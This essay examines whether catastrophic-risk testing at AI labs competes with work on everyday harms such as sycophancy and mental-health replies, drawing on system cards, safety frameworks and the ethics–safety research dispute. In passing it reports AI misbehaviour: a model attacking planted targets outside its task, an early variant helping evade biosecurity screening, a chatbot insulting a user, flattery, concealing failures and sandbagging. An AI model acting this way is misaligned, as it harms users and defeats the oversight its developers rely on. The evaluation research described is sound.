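# Catastrophic-risk evaluation and everyday harm mitigation at AI labs: competition or complement?

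## What are the two kinds of safety work, and how could one crowd out the other?

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before release and monitor it afterwards. Some of this work looks for catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could break into well-defended computers, act outside its developers' control, or help someone build a biological weapon. Other work addresses harms that can arise in everyday use now, such as when a chatbot praises a user's reckless plan, responds badly to someone who mentions suicide, or helps someone track a former partner. The labs call both kinds of work "safety". Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have long disagreed about whether the first kind crowds out the second.

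Catastrophic-risk evaluation means testing whether a model could cause or enable mass death or comparable damage. Everyday harm mitigation means finding and fixing harms that reach individual users or third parties through ordinary use. Crowding out occurs when one kind of work gets less staff, money, computing power, authority or attention because the other gets more. This can happen in either direction, though the usual complaint is that catastrophic-risk evaluation crowds out everyday harm mitigation. The two are complements when one reduces the resources the other needs or makes it more effective.

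### Testing for catastrophe

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm that reaches people one at a time, in separate conversations, does not count as a single incident, however many conversations there are.

Tests of biological risk usually cover laboratory skill, because written instructions alone rarely get anyone through a difficult experiment. For one such test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had carried out themselves. They then wrote 156 questions by planting realistic mistakes in the procedures, describing the failed result, and asking what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its warning line at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra, released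 in September 2026, scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if every question it refused is counted as correct. OpenAI suspects that the test is becoming too easy to be informative, but based on this and other results, it treats the model as able to give dangerous help.

To test hacking, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser, some standard research tools and the goal of breaking in. They supervised but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

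Autonomy tests measure what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking puzzles and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure, where a model could reach it only by attacking systems outside its task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on a planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, with production safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks on two planted targets is little evidence of how Astra would behave in other settings.

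### Limiting everyday harm

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, lists examples that include validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Mitigation can mean changing the reward signals, the scores that make some responses more likely than others during training. It can also mean writing new tests, changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, or bringing back an older version.

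Mental-health work has two parts, deciding what a good reply is and checking whether the model gives it. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standard by 65 to 80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By the time of Astra, OpenAI was testing the model in long conversations with simulated users who push it towards bad answers. Because the simulated user reacts to each reply, the conversation can go wrong in ways that a fixed script would miss. OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, with separate scores for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on a chatbot for support or company).

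A chatbot may harass its user or help one person harass another. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini answered a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents with a string of insults that ended by telling the user to die. The paper proposes more adversarial testing to prevent abusive output, and limits on how much users can interact with the system to contain the damage if it occurs. For the second kind of harassment, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of whether the model helps with tracking and surveillance over several turns of conversation.

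Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm to the physical harm that safety engineers already assess. They leave out systemic harm, such as discrimination spread across institutions, because its causes are too diffuse for existing methods of risk assessment. Those methods can be used to test for flattery, mishandled crises and abuse, so a lab cannot claim that it has no way to look for them.

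### Who does the work, and which tests can stop a release

Job titles differ between labs and change often, but the division of labour is fairly stable. Preparedness or frontier-risk teams run the weapons and hacking tests, often with outside specialists. Alignment researchers study misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Trust-and-safety staff write the rules of use, investigate abuse and close accounts. Model-behaviour designers shape tone and personality. OpenAI says its designers spend hours talking to each new model in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Policy staff turn this work into public commitments and deal with governments. Alignment researchers are the hardest to assign to one kind of safety work, since they are as concerned about a model that lies to please a user as about one that evades its monitors.

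Labs report much of this work in a system card, which they publish with a model to describe its safety tests and their results. A frontier safety framework is a separate published document that sets out which severe risks a lab tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a danger threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Preparedness Team introduced the company's framework in late 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the third version of Google DeepMind's framework.

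A lab stops a release if a model fails a launch-blocking test, but it may only record the results of other tests. In May 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company tested for hallucination and deception mainly to follow progress, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It then promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even though test results showed they had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the standing instructions on its website, and left the fix in training for later models.

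A test can also change a model without delaying it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of an OpenAI model. With its outer filters off, the variant rarely refused to help evade the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request before the launch on November 17.

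### Five things the two could compete for

The most obvious way one kind of work could crowd out the other is by taking its staff. Specialists seldom compete for the same post, because a virologist cannot do a psychiatrist's job. But the engineers who build test environments and automatic graders can work on either problem, so competition for them is likely.

The two kinds of work could also compete for computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after a security incident at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Hard problems from a hacking test played a central part in the incident. Chips that are running a monitor cannot also run simulated conversations with distressed users. But a lab that needs chips for monitoring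 might first cut the share that serves paying customers.

The right to block a launch is less obviously scarce, since a company can give a veto to as many teams as it likes, but its tolerance for delay is limited. If testing for weapons risks has already held up a model for three weeks, someone who asks for a fourth because the model flatters people will have a harder time getting it.

Leaders' attention is also limited. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, sets out work on securing research environments, monitoring models' reasoning, and alignment. Executives busy with this work have less time for problems such as users' emotional reliance on AI. The statement doesn't discuss emotional reliance, but this is weak evidence that they neglected it, because a statement on hacking would be unlikely to say much about it anyway.

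Outside the labs, the two kinds of risk could compete for attention from the public and lawmakers. A legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings, so one on engineered viruses may take the place of one on chatbots and teenagers. Lawmakers' priorities can also affect staffing inside the labs, because a law that requires testing models for weapons risks gives a lab a reason to hire people to do it.

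### Three ways they could help each other

Some failures may share causes. Rewarding a model for user approval can teach it to flatter, and rewarding it for appearing to succeed can teach it to conceal its failures. OpenAI regards deception of users as a plausible proxy for a model's general tendency to put finishing the task above other safety considerations. Anthropic reports sycophancy in its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, alongside risky behaviour that the model initiates. One change to training could therefore help with both kinds of safety work. OpenAI describes something close to this for Astra, whose alignment training covered signs of mental-health trouble as well as hidden malicious instructions.

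It is easier to see how the two kinds of work could share tools. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, with automated attackers that adjust their strategy after each reply. It tests mental-health conversations with simulated users that also adapt. A good simulator, or a good automatic judge of long conversations, should be useful to both teams. But OpenAI does not report that either team borrowed from the other, and teams can develop similar methods separately without saving each other any work.

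The two kinds of work can also share institutions, such as a formal release review, a habit of publishing results, and contracts with outside testers. Once a lab has built these to evaluate weapons risks, adding a sycophancy test takes much less work than starting from nothing. OpenAI's 2025 account can be read as evidence that the two kinds of work compete or that they support each other. The company admitted that it reviewed general model behaviour less formally than the risks it already tracked, which is what one would expect if work on catastrophic risks had left less effort for everyday harms. But its remedy was to add behaviour to its safety review, which it could do because that review was already in place.

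### What would count as evidence

Evidence of crowding out has to show that everyday harm work received fewer resources than it otherwise would have, and that the growth of catastrophic-risk work was the reason. The best evidence would be direct, such as a memo reassigning people, a mental-health test cancelled because weapons tests were using the computers, or a manager's testimony that there was no patience left for another delay. Timing is weaker evidence but still useful, for instance if everyday work shrank after each surge in weapons testing and held steady at labs without a surge. If both kinds of work shrink before a product deadline, product work is probably taking resources from both.

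A hypothetical lab has 100 safety staff, 50 working on catastrophic-risk evaluation and 50 on everyday harm. Its leaders move 20 people from everyday harm to weapons-risk testing.

With a fixed safety budget, the lab ends up with 70 people working on catastrophic risk and 30 on everyday harm. If the leaders had not expanded weapons testing, the everyday-harm team would still have 50 people, so it has lost 20 to the other team.

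If the budget then grows by 20 positions and the leaders replace everyone they moved, the everyday team again has 50 people, though it has lost the experience of those who left. Its share of safety staff has fallen from 50% to about 42%.

In the third case, weapons testing competes with product work for staff. The leaders have already decided to move 20 people from everyday harm to building new features, but the head of weapons testing persuades them to hand over those 20 instead. Weapons testing ends up with 70 people and everyday harm with 30, as under the fixed budget. The everyday team would have shrunk to 30 even without the weapons expansion, so the expansion took 20 people from product work.

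| Case | Staff on catastrophe | Staff on everyday harm | Everyday share | Everyday staff without the weapons expansion | Loss to weapons testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety budget | 70 | 30 | 30% | 50 | 20 |
| Budget grows by 20 | 70 | 50 | 42% | 50 | 0 |
| Rival is product work | 70 | 30 | 30% | 30 | 0 |

Headcounts alone don't distinguish the first case from the third. The zero in the second case assumes that the lab would not have hired the extra 20 people for any other purpose. If the leaders would otherwise have divided the new posts evenly, the everyday team would have reached 60, so weapons testing has left it 10 people smaller than it would have been. The table also leaves out any help between the teams. If the enlarged weapons team builds a simulator that saves the everyday team the work of five people, the loss under the fixed budget is closer to 15 than 20.

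The same caution applies to real figures. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about tracking and surveillance. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but the model's results on child safety and mental health barely changed, and we can't tell from test scores who worked on what.

Mental health might get a small share of a safety report even at a lab that had never tested for weapons, because some results take less space to report and some tests cost less to run. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers simulated mental-health conversations within page 19, while the chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning runs from page 43 to page 71. The mental-health results fit in a small table, and the monitoring results need dozens of charts.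 SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to set the human standard for a single biology test, whereas a lab that has built a simulated user can run thousands of conversations without hiring anyone.

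## What do AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about?

Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community are concerned mainly with bias, power, accountability and the harm AI does now. The AI safety community worries mainly about advanced AI that escapes its developers' control or helps someone cause a disaster. Both think the companies building AI take too little care, but they disagree about which harms should get the next researcher, grant or parliamentary hearing. The complaint that catastrophic-risk work crowds out work on everyday harms comes largely from this dispute.

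### How the dispute became public

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team together, were finishing a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They called these models "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together according to patterns in their training text, without understanding the words. They objected to the energy the models consume and, in a passage that Rolling Stone India quotes, warned that racist and misogynistic views are overrepresented in the training data and that the models could amplify those views.

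Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She set conditions for doing so, and by early December she no longer worked there. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. The episode left many in AI ethics distrustful of lab-funded research on AI's risks.

The argument between AI ethics and AI safety researchers became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduces the letter's demand that all labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's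 *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors criticised it. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" and called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said more bluntly that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

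Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models.

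In June 2023 the journal *Nature* responded to the growing alarm with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, a former head of a research centre on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and the historian Matthew Connelly, then head of such a centre, thought *Nature* had been irresponsible. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) is the fullest reply to the critics from that year.

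Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then turned to the people giving the warnings. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The two most relevant here are effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, and longtermism, which holds that we should give very heavy weight to how our actions affect the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements supply the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also accuses the movements' adherents of using the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

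The two communities overlap. In 2023 the leading AI ethics conference, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), issued a statement urging policymakers to use existing tools against harmful AI. Gebru signed it, and so did David Krueger, Roman Yampolskiy and other researchers known for their warnings about existential risk. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who also signed, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

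### Whose interests does talk of extinction serve?

The critics' most damaging charge is that companies find it convenient to worry about distant catastrophe. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They argue that a company loses nothing by warning about uncontrollable superintelligence if it never arrives, and that profits no longer matter if it does. But a rule against discrimination or emotional manipulation costs the company money this year. A company can therefore fund research on the distant danger, look responsible, and avoid answering for the harm its products already do.

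The behaviour of the executives who signed the extinction statement gives the charge some support. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a 2023 essay on fast.ai, argued that if the industry leaders among the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they would shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They did neither. Executives can answer that a rival would carry on without them, but that answer would excuse almost anything a lab does.

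Safety researchers reply that companies often resist them too. No major lab paused after the March letter. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. A company that only wanted a distraction would have little reason to fight such a bill. The charge that safety work is convenient for companies therefore applies more to voluntary research than to demands for binding limits, which cost companies money whichever community makes them.

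A convenient belief can still be true. Altman had a commercial interest in making his product sound powerful, but Hinton had just left Google and was free to criticise it. The argument from eugenics has a similar weakness, since an idea's origins have no bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The label "TESCREAL" covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to ban it, and Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

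Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application against a specification. AGI has no agreed specification, so nobody can properly test it for safety, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Gebru and Torres would prefer developers to build well-scoped systems, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

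This is a serious objection to any promise that AGI will be safe. It has less force against catastrophic-risk evaluation as labs now practise it, because evaluators test a particular model on a particular task, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a browser. A failure can be informative even though a pass does not show that the model is safe in general. OpenAI did not need a definition of AGI to find that GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked systems outside its task. Such results have also made it harder for critics to call loss of control purely hypothetical, as they could in 2023.

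### Who is already being harmed, and where does the money go?

Ethics researchers start with the people AI has already harmed. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Hanna and Bender, Scientific American, 2023) lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, called the focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to the people and the planet AI affects today. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the pause letter's emphasis on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Researchers have since run experiments on whether warnings about such risks do distract people.

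Price and Connelly find it absurd to suppose that we can't worry about two things at once. They also see the two kinds of risk as connected, because if algorithms that keep people on their devices are worsening a mental-health crisis, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argue that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Both were doctoral students working on AI safety at the time, which is some evidence that people can worry about catastrophe without dismissing present harms.

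This is a good answer to *Nature*, which had told people to stop talking about one of the two risks, since a person can worry about both. But it doesn't help someone whose grant application has just failed, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both.

Loi and colleagues argue that emotional manipulation of users can be neglected when existential-risk research takes a large share of alignment funding. They estimate that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, spent $336 million on alignment-focused safety research. They also say the foundation's fellowship programme placed someone in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

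Whether this is crowding out depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. AI ethics lost no funding if they would have spent the $336 million on malaria nets, but it may have lost a great deal if they would have funded some kind of AI research anyway. Loi and colleagues do not establish which is true, nor do they show that Heinrich would have had other priorities without the fellow. A large new funder could also draw people away from ethics research without reducing its budget, because students choose topics partly by where the jobs are.

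### The argument from stakes

Safety researchers prioritize preventing catastrophe because it would be large and irreversible. Price and Connelly put the principle in terms of errors, saying that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than doing an unnecessary blood test. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

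Price and Connelly's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster seals, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the crew of seven died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true figure was nearer one in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly propose a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

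It isn't obvious what should correspond to a flight, and one chance in ten million per model, per year or per conversation would be very different standards. But the conclusion does not need a precise number. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 expected deaths, and many AI researchers think the chance is far higher. Price and Connelly argue that *Nature* should not have dismissed the danger without a comparable body of expertise on the other side, though they do not say that these researchers are right.

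Loi and colleagues object to a more ambitious version of the argument, in which longtermists count future generations too. Suppose, for example, that one programme would certainly prevent 10,000 deaths from everyday harm, while another would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only people alive today, the second programme saves 8,000 lives on average, fewer than the first. Counting a trillion future people as well, it saves more than a million, about a hundred times as many as the first.

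The result now depends on two numbers that nobody can check. If the true reduction in risk is one in a hundred million, the two programmes come out about equal. Loi and colleagues point out that such probabilities are experts' personal judgments about an unprecedented event, not frequencies observed over many trials. They reject the method on moral grounds as well, because someone who believes that people have rights won't accept that a large enough benefit elsewhere makes up for violating them. They also suspect that the calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes. For example, violations of human rights could erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against an existential threat, but few people try to estimate the probability of that.

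They accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other in principle. But they think this fails wherever longtermist calculations dominate, because any chance of extinction then outweighs any present harm. This is a good objection to letting such calculations decide everything, but many safety researchers don't rely on them. Price and Connelly base their case on people alive today, and a lab can test whether a model helps with biological weapons without taking any view on the far future.

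Irreversibility also separates catastrophic from everyday harm less clearly than safety researchers sometimes suggest. A biased hiring system can be corrected and its victims compensated, but some everyday harms are permanent, such as a death after a chatbot mishandles a crisis. Extinction differs because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This is a strong reason to look for the danger in advance, but it is not enough to decide how many of a lab's hundred safety staff should do so.

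Some safety researchers also complain that engineers often cannot turn a demand for justice or inclusion into a change to a model's training. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Gebru and Torres make a similar complaint about AGI, so each side accuses the other of working on something too vague to test. The scoping argument has some force against broad critiques of institutions, but much less against work on flattery or on responses to suicidal users, for which labs already have measurable standards.

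### Proposals for working together

Attempts to reconcile the two sides began before the open letters. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" unite as "societalists", who develop AI for society's benefit, against "intellectualists", who develop it because it is interesting. He argued that changing the norms of computer science would then serve both presentists and futurists. He also thought it would often help to emphasise near-term AI, since more people already cared about it.

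Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh kept the two sets of concerns but looked for links between them in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that rules and research habits developed around today's systems will shape how people handle later ones, and that methods for making current systems reliable may carry over. This would give each side a direct stake in the other's work, whereas Baum thinks they need only a common cause.

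Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone doubted that "near-term" and "long-term" were useful categories. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they separated four questions that the labels combine: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. For example, help with a biological weapon is an extreme and uncertain harm, but it is hardly long-term, because OpenAI already treats a released model as able to provide it. Emotional reliance involves current models and ordinary users, but nobody knows what decades of it would do. Separating these questions makes disagreements easier to identify, though labs still have to decide what to fund.

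In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas apply to AI policy the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical step while disagreeing about the principles behind it. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both support independent audits of AI companies without having to persuade each other. The approach works well for measures that serve both purposes, but it offers little help when an auditor has time to test for either bias or weapons risks but not both.

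After the disputes of 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher suggested in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that researchers separate two debates. One is about how likely and how serious a particular risk is. The other is about the politics of risk, including who gains when a given danger dominates the news. Much of the exchange over the extinction statement confused the two. Critics often used evidence that Altman benefits from a warning, which is about politics, as though it settled how likely or serious the risk was.

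Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, goes furthest towards merging the two agendas. In *Two types of AI existential risk* she distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In the second, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society's institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have withstood. If she is right, preventing some everyday harms helps prevent catastrophe. Labs' tests would miss this kind of catastrophe because they look for damage from a single incident.

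However, her account gives labs a reason to address everyday harms only when those harms weaken institutions, and many don't. A chatbot that insults a student or encourages a man's delusions is unlikely to destabilize a government. Someone who justified mental-health testing only as a way to prevent collapse would have to drop it if the link between everyday harms and collapse proved weak. That link is also hard to test because it involves many causes over many years.

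### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller studied how far apart the two communities are by looking at who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords and pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords. These two groups were almost equal in size, and another 609 papers matched both kinds of keyword. They labeled each author based on that author's papers.

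By this measure, 83.1% of collaborations are within one community, compared with about half if people chose co-authors without regard to field. But authors are labeled using the same papers that link them, so two people who have only ever written together always get the same label, whatever they work on. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random. Shuffling also removes this built-in match, so the check can't be used to tell how much of the 83.1% is due to the match.

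Mixed authors pose another problem because they make up 51% of the network (which excludes anyone with only one paper). Roytburg and Miller probably either left them out or assigned each to one side, because their percentages for safety authors, ethics authors and the whole network fit together exactly if the calculation has only two groups. Leaving mixed authors out would remove the people most likely to work across the divide.

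Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that about 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the communities. They kept this wording in the version published in July 2026, but their detailed results count authors, not papers. The shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher passes through the best-connected 5% of authors 88.1% of the time. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4%. So most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics, and arises because a few prolific people connect the other authors in most co-authorship networks.

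The distances between safety and ethics researchers are also smaller than talk of a schism suggests. Of safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Pairs of ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be that close, at 15.0%.

Classification errors could push these results either way. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and its choices about which to keep closely matched those of human checkers, but each paper's side still depended on the keywords. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so a purely technical paper could match both and count as mixed, which would make the fields look closer. A wrong label on a joint paper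 also applies to all its authors, so they still appear to be on the same side.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They sorted about 3,550 papers by origin. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the safety papers came from 35 organisations, individual researchers and an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). A language model then scored each paper on whether it engages with the disagreement between the fields and whether it integrates their concerns. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

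| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement: leaves the disagreement alone | Low | Low | about 3,370 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: sets the concerns side by side | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
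| Critical bridging: works through differences towards shared problems | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. This fits the public record, in which the ethics side wrote most of the attacks. Safety researchers may have attacked less because they already had money and influence with politicians, rather than because they were more open-minded.

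Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the model assigned it to any paper with two low scores, and 95.4% of papers fall under it. Someone who writes about the internal circuits of a neural network and never mentions fairness may be sticking to the subject. Without figures for other pairs of neighbouring fields, we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

To check the model, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores when persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not independent of the model. The sample also included only 100 of the papers the model had labelled disengaged. If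 the model was wrong about 3% of all the papers it labelled disengaged, there would be about 100 more engaged papers in addition to the 163 it found. Disengagement would still exceed 90%, but the comparisons between the three rare modes could change considerably.

Sorting papers by origin misclassifies some of them. A paper on jailbreaks, for example, counts as ethics if its authors presented it at an ethics conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and probably includes much of the work that connects ethics and safety.

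Judging by the subjects of their papers, the two fields are closest on values. About 30% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, against 10% of the disengaged ones, often by applying a safety method such as reward modelling to the question of whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack. Both fields cover everyday harms. Emotional over-reliance on AI emerged as a category of risk in the ethics papers, and sycophancy in the safety papers. A lab that divided its staff along the same lines would assign these two harms to separate teams, even though a chatbot's flattery can keep users talking to it.

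## How do labs' safety frameworks rank catastrophic and everyday harms?

Labs have to decide which harms to prioritize, and they publish part of that decision in their frontier safety frameworks. The dangers a framework covers are subject to thresholds, required safeguards and a formal review. Other documents cover the remaining harms, usually with fewer predetermined responses. OpenAI states its criteria for including a harm in its framework, so we can check whether a widespread everyday harm would meet them.

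### OpenAI's bar for severe harm

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its wider safety work also covers lesser harms. OpenAI set the bar high so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Its concern is that rare disasters would otherwise get too little attention, whereas the usual complaint is that work on them crowds out work on everyday harms.

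OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Biological weapons are a clear case:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm, for example from laboratory advice to the release of a pathogen.
- Measurable: tests of the model's capabilities closely track the potential for harm, as a test of laboratory troubleshooting is meant to do.
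- Severe: the harm could reach the level in OpenAI's definition.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same skills. A state laboratory could make a dangerous pathogen long before then, but a novice could not.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

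Three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

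OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and safeguards. It makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI also has five "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but might contribute to severe harm later. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in a safety test than in real use. None of the five concerns the well-being of ordinary users.

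The events of August 2026 show how much a tracked risk can influence a lab's decisions. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and it was also dealing with the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported on August 18 that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security. The breach might have caused much of this delay even without a framework, but the threshold, written down 16 months earlier, had given OpenAI a reason to slow its research.

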